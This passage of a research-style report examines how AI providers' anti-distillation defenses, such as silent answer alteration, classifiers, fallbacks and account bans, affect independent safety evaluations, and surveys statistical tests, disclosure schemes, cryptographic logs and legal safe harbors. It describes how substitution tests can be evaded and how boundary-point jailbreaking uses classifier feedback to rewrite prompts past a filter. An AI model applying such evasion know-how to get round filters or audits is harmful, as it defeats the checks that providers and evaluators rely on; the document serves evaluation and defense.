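Bans cost the companies money, which gives them a reason to be careful. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that customers who broke any of its rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A research group with a $500 monthly limit brings in so little by comparison that this incentive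 hardly protects it.

Public evidence of bans that wrongly hit testers is thin, and the case closest to an evaluation involves a business. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an anonymous post of November 24 on the technology forum Hacker News. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train a model and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that automated benchmarks had caused the accusation. The company ran them whenever it changed its AI settings, to check that results had not worsened.

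Nobody has confirmed the story. The author did not publish Anthropic's message or reply to questions in the thread, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by November 26. The story is plausible because such benchmarks send repetitive prompts in sudden bursts. They tend to repeat the same questions for months, whereas someone copying a model would soon gain more from new ones. An accused company could offer its test files and the dates of its software changes as evidence, but it could not prove that it had never trained a model on the answers.

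The lack of a well-documented case of a safety researcher being wrongly banned or refused an account is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. A team that loses its account halfway through a study may have no result to publish, and a team that never gets an account has only a rejected application to report. Blocks by content filters are much better documented because companies such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis finished their tests and published how often the filters had interfered.

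### Who cannot repeat a study

Anthropic refuses to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. As a result, Chinese academics with no connection to copying cannot use an ordinary account to check published findings about Claude. They could go through a reseller, but that would break Anthropic's terms, and the reseller might give them answers from a cheaper model.

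Researchers in other countries may have to prove who they are. In February Anthropic said that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because people most commonly exploited these routes to open fraudulent accounts. This is a serious argument against lighter checks for academics, since copiers would have a strong incentive to pose as them. But Anthropic did not say how many fraudulent accounts came through each route, or how many genuine applicants failed the stricter checks. Independent researchers are likely to find the checks hardest to pass, because no university can vouch for them.

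Other researchers lack the budget for large tests. A laboratory in Anthropic's highest standard tier could run the 400,000-request test on Fable 5.2 in a little over four hours. A doctoral student in the entry tier would need at least four months under the spending cap, unless Anthropic raised it. The filters could change before the student finished, as Fable 5's did between Mercor's two tests.

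## Testing whether two accounts receive the same model

A researcher who stays within an account's limits still can't assume that the account returns the same answers as other accounts. Two teams can check by sending the same prompts and comparing the answers. But answers vary even when the provider has changed nothing, so the teams first need to know how much variation is normal.

### Why identical requests get different answers

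At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that an open-weight Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

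The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

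When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the server slower, increasing the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42 in a test on a smaller model.

Researchers cannot test for a changed model by looking for exact matches between outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several companies that host open-weight models and to their own copies of the same models, with every model set to choose the most likely token. The companies' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

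### Updates and faults

Model updates can change scores far more than rounding does. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent between the two versions, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period.

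The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version of GPT-4 wrote out and the June version skipped, so the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for steps, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent, so GPT-4 had not necessarily become much worse at mathematics. The June version also called almost every number composite, and since half the numbers were prime, it scored about 50 percent. The study shows how much an update can change a score. It does not show that OpenAI secretly changed a model under a fixed name, because developers could choose between the two versions by date.

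*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how easily a provider could secretly change a system's behavior. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a system's behavior without public disclosure. A new safety classifier can count even if the weights stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documents of nine providers. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented a name that fixes one version, and only two listed which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reach is the one in the published safety tests.

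Faults can also make results differ between accounts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Two teams testing that model could have got different scores even though Anthropic intended to treat them alike.

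### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects one set of answers from a trusted source, such as the original weights or the same API at an earlier date, and another from the API they want to check, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution. A researcher can use the same test to compare two accounts.

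The test needs a measure of distance between the two sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. Let S₁₁ be the average count for pairs within the first set, S₂₂ the average within the second, and S₁₂ the average for pairs with one answer from each. The distance is

S₁₁ + S₂₂ − 2S₁₂

Statisticians call this kind of measure a maximum mean discrepancy. If both accounts reach the same model, answers from different accounts should match about as often as answers from the same account, and the distance should be near zero. Suppose 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average within each account but at 10 between accounts. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4.

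A permutation test shows whether a distance of 4 is more than chance would produce. The tester shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. After 1,000 shuffles, the tester counts how many gave a distance of 4 or more. If fewer than 5 percent did, the accounts differ at the 5 percent significance level. The tester doesn't need to know how noisy the server is, because ordinary noise affects the shuffled sets too. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew extra samples from the reference model instead of shuffling, but they found the same trends with the permutation test.

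"Model Equality Testing" used 250 answers from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts, with up to 50 tokens per answer. It tested for watermarked models and quantized ones, whose weights the provider has stored less precisely to save money. The median power, meaning the chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent.

The test's power to detect a change depended heavily on the model and the type of change. For one watermark, power ranged from 43 percent on Gemma-2 9B to 100 percent on Llama-3 8B. For 8-bit quantization of Gemma-2 9B, it was 6 percent, the same as the false alarm rate. The test nearly always detected a swap to a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where power was about 75 percent. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though its prompts were Wikipedia passages.

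In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a company's hosted version of one of four Llama models. They found that 11 gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies in the study and among those that passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

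The difference a test detects can be trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the distance test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21 percent of trials.

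### Later methods

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers on their own copy of the model and scores every answer, including the API's, by how highly that copy ranks its tokens. If the API runs the same model, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. If its scores cluster at one end across prompts, the models differ. The prompts can come from ordinary conversations, which a provider would find harder to recognize as a test than ten repeats of one question. The test reliably detected a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules but often missed 8-bit quantization.

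*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the risk that a sensitive test may wrongly flag honest companies for substitution because they run the same open model with different temperatures and default instructions. When the researchers adjusted the two earlier tests to tolerate these differences, neither ever detected a company that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with another model. API-TAIL first corrects for an overall difference in temperature, then counts individual answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the named model. It detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. Two accounts at one provider should have the same temperature and default instructions, so a comparison between them needs to tolerate less variation.

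Both methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on Claude or GPT models. Outsiders can still compare a closed model with itself at another time or through another account.

The cheapest test uses token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token with its probabilities and compare the averages from two periods. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and suspected 37 changes, none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. However, only 23 percent of the endpoints available to them through the aggregator OpenRouter returned probabilities, and researchers can't use the method on Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

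The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Near temperature zero, an unchanged model keeps producing both tokens, while even a slightly different model tends to settle on one. To find such prompts, the tester sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. For most commercial APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester must be able to set the temperature. The method would probably work less well on a model that reasons before answering, because its first visible token depends on a long hidden trace.

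*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using reasoning summaries as the only evidence of a model's identity. A separate model writes these summaries, so a change of summarizer might be mistaken for a change of main model.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a provider that recognizes the test could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Several text answers per prompt | Give normal answers to repeated prompts |
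| Rank-based test | One text answer per prompt, and the weights | Give normal answers to prompts where a change would show |
| API-TAIL | One text answer per prompt, and the weights | Substitute a closely related model |
| Token probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | Withhold them, or store old values and return those |
| Border inputs | Control of the temperature, and many one-token answers | Give normal answers to very short prompts |

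Cai and colleagues also found that a provider that doesn't recognize the test can still escape detection by changing only some answers. When they replaced 20 percent of a model's answers with those of a quantized version, Model Equality Testing detected the change about as often as it raised false alarms. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions another evasion method, GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the answers that identify a stronger one.

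These papers mostly assume that a company wants to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. A provider defending itself against copying can pass these tests without trying to evade them. If it alters only its answers to requests that resemble distillation, it will respond normally to the letter "x" or a random short prompt. The account could pass such a test every hour while the provider altered the answers in the study. Researchers should therefore take the test prompts from the study itself.

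### A test with three accounts

A direct test for unequal treatment uses a new account, an established account at the same institution and an account at a second institution. Researchers send the same prompts from all three on the same day, with the same settings and the most specific model name available. Software randomizes the order of requests across the accounts, so that a server fault or model update during the test affects them about equally. The researchers save every record of a fallback, a block or omitted reasoning, so that they do not mistake a documented defense for a hidden one.

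The teams can start with Model Equality Testing, using 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt from each account. This could reveal changes in style or reasoning that don't affect accuracy.

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| All three accounts agree | The provider treats them alike, alters all of them or makes changes too small to detect |
| Only the new account differs | The provider has stricter rules for new accounts, or has flagged this one |
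| Only the established account differs | Older rules still apply to it, or the provider has flagged it for past use |
| Only the second institution differs | The provider has flagged it, or its region or organization settings differ |

If the texts differ, the teams still need to find out whether the difference affects the results of a study. That takes many more questions. To compare two accounts, the number of questions each must answer is about

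n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average accuracy and d is the difference the teams want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80 percent. For a difference of 2 percentage points around 80 percent accuracy, n is 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0004 = 6,272. **Each account therefore has to answer roughly 6,000 independent questions.**

Large differences are much easier to detect than small ones. If an altered account scored 60 percent and a normal one 80 percent, about 80 questions per account would be enough. A 1-point difference would take about 25,000 per account. By the same formula, detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5 to 7 percent would take about 2,200 dangerous prompts per account.

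Three accounts allow three comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm by chance. If the teams divide the 5 percent significance level among the comparisons, each account needs about 8,400 questions to detect the 2-point difference, or over 25,000 requests in total.

Few benchmarks are that large, although MMLU has about 14,000 questions. The teams may need fewer questions if they compare the accounts question by question, because questions that both accounts get right or both get wrong add no noise to the difference. If the two accounts give different results on 10 percent of questions, about 2,000 questions are enough. The teams can estimate this percentage in advance by asking the established account the same questions twice. They could also repeat a small set of questions many times, but a watermark can make the repeated answers correlated.

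The test may look like copying, because three accounts sending the same questions on the same day resemble the groups of harmless accounts that set off Khilar's detector. The provider might then alter the answers to all three accounts, and those answers would again match each other. The teams can catch this by running the 250-answer text comparison at the start and end of the test. If an account's late answers differ from its early ones, something changed during the test.

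### What a difference means

A significant result shows that the accounts received different outputs, but not why. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how well one audit distinguishes a change of model from a change of settings. The audit flagged a different underlying model in 78 percent of trials and a small change in temperature in only 8 percent. But it also flagged 61 percent of trials in which only the amount of reasoning had changed. US agencies recommend reducing reasoning, among other changes, for suspected copiers, so a tester could mistake that defense for a substitute model.

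The provider could explain the difference, but it may refuse. The researchers who tracked token probabilities in 2025 asked four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

The test also can't show which account has the true model. For an open-weight model, researchers can compare each account's outputs with those of the published weights. For a closed model, agreement between two accounts doesn't prove that a third, which differs, has the wrong model. The two might belong to institutions known for heavy testing and both have been flagged, while the third is a new account that receives what ordinary customers get. All three accounts would agree if the provider altered the same answers for everyone, as Anthropic's silent safeguard on Fable 5 might have done.

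A nonsignificant result does not prove that two accounts receive the same model. A test with 80 percent power misses one in five real differences of the size it was designed to detect. Teams should publish the range of differences consistent with their data. If both accounts answer 6,272 questions and score 80 percent, that range is about 1.4 percentage points in either direction.

Cai and colleagues consider a trusted execution environment the most robust way to prove which model is running. This sealed part of a processor can certify which program and weights it has loaded. When they ran a small Llama model in one under heavy load, it produced about 3 percent fewer tokens per second. The provider would have to install the system and give outsiders a way to recognize the correct weights. The certificate would not cover any filter or added instruction that the provider applied outside the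 sealed part.

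## Telling researchers about a defense without helping copiers

External testing would be more reliable if providers told users about every answer they altered or blocked. Researchers could then discard those answers or ask the question another way. But copiers would receive the same notices and learn which of their attempts had failed. Britain's AI Security Institute has published an attack, boundary-point jailbreaking, that exploits this kind of feedback. It repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided only by whether a classifier flagged each version.

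If a provider doesn't tell users when their requests are flagged, a copier needs more requests to find out which wordings trigger the defense. Suppose the provider secretly lowers accuracy from 80 to 60 percent on flagged requests. A copier would need about 80 answers to each wording to notice the drop, but only one if flagged answers carried a notice. Testing 100 wordings would take 8,000 requests instead of 100. A large copier could easily send that many, since 8,000 is less than 0.1 percent of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. If accuracy secretly fell by only 2 points, the same search would take about 630,000 requests, or 5 percent of MiniMax's total.

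Keeping a defense secret therefore works best for hiding subtle alterations, though subtle alterations probably also do less damage to a student model. Secrecy also hides them from researchers, because few tests have the thousands of questions needed to detect a 2-point drop in score.

### Who learns what, and when

| Form of disclosure | What a researcher learns | What a copier learns |
|---|---|---|
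| Visible notice | Immediately, which answers to discard | Immediately, which attempts failed |
| Machine-readable reason | The same, plus the type of defense, in a form that software can count | The same, in a form that software can use to improve prompts |
| Dated changelog of defenses | After each change, whether two studies faced the same defenses | When to test its prompts again |
| Published trigger rates | Before a study, how often standard tests set off a defense | Which kinds of task set it off least |
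| Promise never to alter text silently | Before a study, that any interference will be visible | That the answers it receives are genuine |
| Confidential disclosure to an auditor | Whether the auditor found a problem | Almost nothing |
| Delayed disclosure | Before publication, which answers to discard | The same, if it passes as a researcher and waits |

When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's API returns one of five categories, or an empty category if none fits: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" or "general_harms". None of the five covers distillation in general, so the category might be empty if an account's volume or repetition caused the block. Evaluators would then know that a classifier had blocked their request, but not that it had mistaken them for copiers.

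Evaluators can also miss a fallback. A marker in the response normally shows where one model took over from another. But if the API sends a later turn straight to the fallback model, that turn has no marker, because no model refused it. To catch such turns, a script also has to check the model name and the record of attempts. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the Inspect software counts fallbacks for each test item and can report a refusal as an error. By default, it sends refusals on for scoring, where they typically get zero, as genuine failures do.

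OpenAI gives some users a less detailed signal. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may suspend access to its cyber models if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds, and requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". Researchers learn that their account has a problem, but not which requests caused it. A copier probing a similar defense against distillation would also learn less, because it would get one piece of information per suspension instead of one per request.

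A dated changelog of defenses would help in cases like Mercor's, where a new classifier apparently lowered a score although the model's name stayed the same. Companies already publish changelogs for models. OpenAI's, for example, records that the name "chat-latest" moved to a new version on August 6. For OpenAI's biology and chemistry safeguards, however, *Safety checks* warns only that the enforcement criteria may change with usage or new models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic faced complaints earlier in the year after quietly changing its programming tool, Claude Code.

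A provider could also include in every response a code that identifies the current version of its defenses. OpenAI's models have returned a similar code, "system_fingerprint", for the server setup, and Microsoft advises developers to use it to watch for changes. But that code can vary too often to be a good guide. In the forum thread *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a user reported two different codes from four requests to the same model. A code for defenses should change only when the defenses do. It should also be the same for every account, since copiers could learn from a special code that the provider had flagged them.

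A provider could run standard benchmarks through its filters before each release and publish the trigger rates. The tester seconds0 did this for Fable 5 with 120 questions, and Anthropic could do it with thousands. Average rates would do little to help a copier predict whether a particular wording would trigger a filter. For a distillation filter, the provider would also have to state how many accounts it used and how fast they sent requests, because such filters can react to patterns of use. The published rates would be too low if the provider exempted well-known benchmark questions from the filters, but evaluators could check for this by rewording some of them.

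A provider can promise not to change responses silently without revealing how its filter works. When Anthropic reversed its policy on Fable 5, it told developers that they would see a fallback "every time it happens", according to the statement Willison reproduces. That commitment covered requests about frontier LLM development. A general promise would have to define alteration carefully, because Anthropic already summarizes reasoning and watermarks text. The promise would also rule out the secret changes that the US agencies recommend, though a provider could still block requests and ban accounts.

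Outsiders could test such a promise only by comparing accounts, which is difficult. Signed responses would make it easier to hold a provider to it. *AEX* (2026) proposes that APIs attach verifiable evidence linking each request to its response. That evidence could include a statement that the provider had not altered the answer, and researchers could present the statement if it later proved false. The same evidence could expose unofficial services that present themselves as a company's API. *AEX* cites an audit that found 17 such services in 187 papers.

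In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological dangers. They recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A research team could not tell from a similar general statement about distillation defenses whether the answers it received from a model had been changed.

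An auditor could instead tell each team only how many of its answers the provider altered. Suppose a team finds 50 harmful answers among 1,000, and the auditor confirms that the provider altered 12 of the 1,000. Without the alterations, the rate would have been between 3.8 and 6.2 percent. The team gets a useful range without learning which requests set off the defense. The auditor should refuse to give counts for overlapping sets of requests, because a copier could subtract one count from another to find out which requests set off the defense.

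### Delayed disclosure with a fingerprinted log

With delayed disclosure, a provider keeps alterations secret at first but reveals them to researchers before the researchers publish. This scheme is an illustration, and no company runs it. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) compares to committing to a message and opening it later. Until it is opened, the commitment reveals nothing about the message, and its maker cannot open it to show a different one.

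A provider can make a commitment with a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The scheme would have four steps:

1. For every request, the provider writes a log entry containing the time, the request, the answer, the word "altered" or "unaltered", and a long random number. It hashes the entry and gives the user the result as a receipt.
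2. Each day the provider hashes the receipts in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains. It signs this fingerprint and publishes it.
3. Before publishing a study, the researchers send in their receipts. The provider opens the matching entries and supplies the hashes that connect them to the published fingerprint.
4. The researchers repeat the calculation. If they arrive at the same fingerprint, these are the entries that the provider logged that day.

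The random number keeps the alteration secret during the delay. Without it, users, who know their own request and answer, could hash the entry with "altered" and then with "unaltered" and see which version matched the receipt. The log has to include every request, because if only altered answers came with receipts, users could tell that an answer had been altered by whether it had one. Even on a day with a billion requests, connecting an entry to the fingerprint takes only 30 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

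Suppose a team sends 5,000 dangerous requests and gets 300 harmful answers, a rate of 6 percent. The team learns from the opened entries that the provider altered 400 answers, of which 70 were harmful. The other 4,600 answers include 230 harmful ones, a rate of 5 percent. The team can publish both figures. Leaving out the 400 prompts could bias the result if they differ from the rest, so ideally the provider should answer them again with the defense switched off.

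A matching fingerprint proves that the provider fixed the entries before it saw the team's results, so it cannot later change "altered" to "unaltered" to discredit a critical study. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that a model's owner could game an audit by deleting logs, but here the researchers would still have the receipt for a deleted entry. According to *VCT* (2026), which adapts such logs to conversations with language models, a signature also makes it hard for a company to deny publishing a particular version.

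Outsiders must still trust the provider to record true entries, because the fingerprint cannot show whether they were true when written. A provider could alter an answer, log it as unaltered and pass every check. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, reduces this problem by letting outsiders inspect the entries, but they could not inspect a log of private conversations.

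An auditor with access to the provider's servers could compare randomly chosen entries with records of what the servers did. If 1 percent of entries were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the provider lied about only 1 entry in 10,000, perhaps to mislead one critic, the same sample would have a 3 percent chance of including a false entry.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a related way to detect a substituted model. With each answer, the provider returns a commitment to the model's raw scores. The auditor reveals its identity and requests a proof only after receiving the commitment, when the provider can no longer change what it did for the auditor. The design checks whether the promised model was running, but does not list altered answers.

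A copier could abuse this by posing as a research group, waiting for the entries and removing the altered answers from its training data. It would also learn which wordings had avoided the defense. That knowledge becomes less useful as the provider updates its filters, but the cleaned answers remain useful for training. With a limit of 10,000 entries per study, a copier would need 100 fake studies to clean a million answers this way. But it might need fewer, because 10,000 labeled examples could be enough to train a program that recognizes altered answers in the rest of its data.

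The provider could show the entries only to an auditor, who would give researchers the totals, but the researchers could then no longer discard individual answers. Identity checks like those for vetted access would also help. A longer delay protects the filters better but makes the information less useful to researchers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so with a 90-day delay, the first teams to test Fable 5 would have learned about altered answers after Fable 5.1 came out.

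### Is secrecy necessary?

Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is the best-known argument in computer security against relying on secrecy. It holds that a system should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) connects the principle to limits on what a test of an AI defense may withhold from the attacker.

Past failures support this rule. Libon and colleagues cite defenses for image classifiers, artists' work and chatbots that passed tests against fixed attackers but failed once attackers adapted. If a provider keeps its defense secret, independent researchers can't easily test it against attackers who adapt, and a real copier may be the first to test it seriously.

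Software security has also long used delayed disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw commonly tells the company first and publishes the details later, often after 90 days, so the company has time to fix it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs because researchers discovered that token probabilities leaked part of a model's weights, and the published papers let other companies learn from the mistake.

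The comparison is weaker for classifiers. A cipher's designer can publish the whole method and keep only the key secret, but a classifier has no key. Its secret is the boundary between what it flags and what it allows, and every notice reveals a little of that boundary. A company can often fix a software flaw with one update, but it cannot anticipate every wording that might get past a classifier. Spam filter operators have similar reasons for not publishing their exact rules.

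Kerckhoffs' principle fits some distillation defenses better than others. Watermarks and encrypted reasoning depend on keys, so providers can explain how they work without making them useless. For classifiers, the principle supports disclosing that they exist and what they are for, but it does not settle whether providers should announce every block.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a provider can tell users when it blocks a request and still greatly reduce copying, if Anthropic's figures are right. Its API labels blocked attempts to extract reasoning, and in October the company reported early evidence of a steep drop in the reasoning that copiers obtain. It discourages probing by charging for blocked attempts, tightening rate limits and banning accounts. A search like boundary-point jailbreaking also produces many flagged requests, which a provider can notice. This was not a controlled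 comparison, so a silent classifier might have worked even better or caught fewer innocent users.

### What evaluators should report

Notices help readers only if evaluators record and publish them. A report on a model tested through an API should include these details:

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Account type, age and usage tier, and any reseller or cloud platform | Providers apply some rules only to certain accounts |
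| First and last dates of testing | Filters can change while the model's name stays the same |
| Full model identifier, and the model named in each response | A fallback model may have answered |
| Refusals, blocks and fallbacks, by category | Readers can recalculate the score under other rules |
| Reasoning settings, including whether summaries were on | They affect both the answers and the visible evidence |
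| Number of dropped reasoning blocks | A replayed conversation may lack earlier reasoning |
| Rate limits reached, retries and total requests | Errors can look like failures, and heavy use can set off a defense |

Existing standards cover only part of this list. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises outside evaluators to record the model version, provider, reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. Its recommendations do not include the account's age, the account's rate limits or the number of dropped reasoning blocks.

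The group also warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, and recommends comparing early results with the developer's scores or other published evaluations. This comparison can reveal a serious fault, but it can't be done for a new test, which has no earlier scores. Evaluators who use the developer's scores also rely on the company they are supposed to be checking.

The standard by McCaslin and colleagues requires developers to state the exact model version and which safety measures were active. Its summary checklist has no item for test dates or accounts, perhaps because developers test their models internally.

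Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, come closer with VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes the model identifier, access method, dates and reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting the three core items, which include the model version and the reasoning mode, would take about two sentences. Only 18.4 percent of the papers they examined in full gave the date of testing, and among those on reasoning models, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was on. Their sample leaned towards medicine and education, so the figures may not hold for safety research.

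*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds restrictions on access and any cryptographic commitments, such as the hash of an unpublished research plan. A team could publish a hash of its planned prompts and schedule before testing. If the provider later accused it of copying, the team could reveal the plan and show that its requests matched it. This would be better evidence than a plan produced after the accusation, though a copier could also prepare a plan and publish its hash in advance.

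A detailed report can also help copiers, for example by listing which prompts a filter missed. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies and developers. Evaluators could publish how many prompts the filter blocked in each category and share the individual prompts only with the provider and trusted reviewers.

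## Exemptions and special access for safety researchers

Researchers can use notices and logs to identify which answers a defense changed, but not to learn what the model would have written without it. For that, they need either an exemption (an account on which the provider switches off some defenses) or deeper access, such as full reasoning traces. A European code for AI companies contains terms for both.

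### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice describes one way to fulfill them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may choose another way, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

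After releasing a model, a company that signs the Code has to give "an adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's chains of thought (its reasoning traces), "if available";
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that its developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with its reasoning.

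The access is for studying what the Act calls systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation. A company does not have to provide access for a model about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment.

These terms would lift some distillation defenses, but the Code doesn't specify whether a summary counts as a chain of thought, or whether reasoning that a company hides from every user is "available". A company could argue that it isn't. However, the same measure mentions chains of thought that companies could monitor but outsiders cannot see, so the drafters knew that companies hide them. If the clause excluded hidden reasoning, it would add little to what evaluators can already read.

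The Code also defines the third version by its safeguards against the risk under study. A watermark or anti-copying filter might not count as such a safeguard, so a company could provide a helpful-only model with both still switched on. The free-access clause does not mention token probabilities. An appendix on the full pre-release assessment covers them, entitling evaluation teams, "as appropriate", to logits and the model's internal calculations. It suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

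Companies that sign also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

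The Code does not define technical retaliation. Banning an evaluator because of a critical paper would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers an automatic filter that wrongly flags a test as distillation, though the evaluator might also lose their account this way.

The rules on stored data could conflict with detecting distillation. A company may store and analyze these evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. Read literally, this rule would stop the company from searching the evaluators' traffic for signs of distillation, unless it counted distillation as part of that risk. For outside evaluations before release, the company needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyze any prompts and answers. ARC Prize wanted similar protection for its private puzzles when it declined to test Fable 5.

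### Safe harbors for uninvited testers

The Code mainly helps evaluators a company has selected. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed two voluntary commitments that would protect anyone who tests a released model in good faith.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue, waives any terms of service that forbid the research, and treats the work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Under the technical safe harbor, it promises "all reasonable efforts to not penalize" the accounts of good-faith researchers, offers an appeal, and restores accounts penalized by mistake. Researchers must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Neither safe harbor protects them from criminal charges.

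Longpre and colleagues insist that a company should not be the only judge of who acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, which did not involve distillation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had tested its image generator for plagiarism. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

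The proposal fits distillation defenses imperfectly. "Penalize" clearly covers a suspension, but it may not cover a fallback or a silent alteration. The safe harbor also depends on judging researchers' conduct afterward, which works badly against copying. By the time a company learns that a supposed researcher has trained a model on its traces, it cannot get them back. It could still sue, but the threat of a lawsuit would deter a university in California more than a company in a country where American judgments are hard to enforce.

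*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. Such a system would have suited the weakness in encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI said affected several companies' models.

### How much access a test needs

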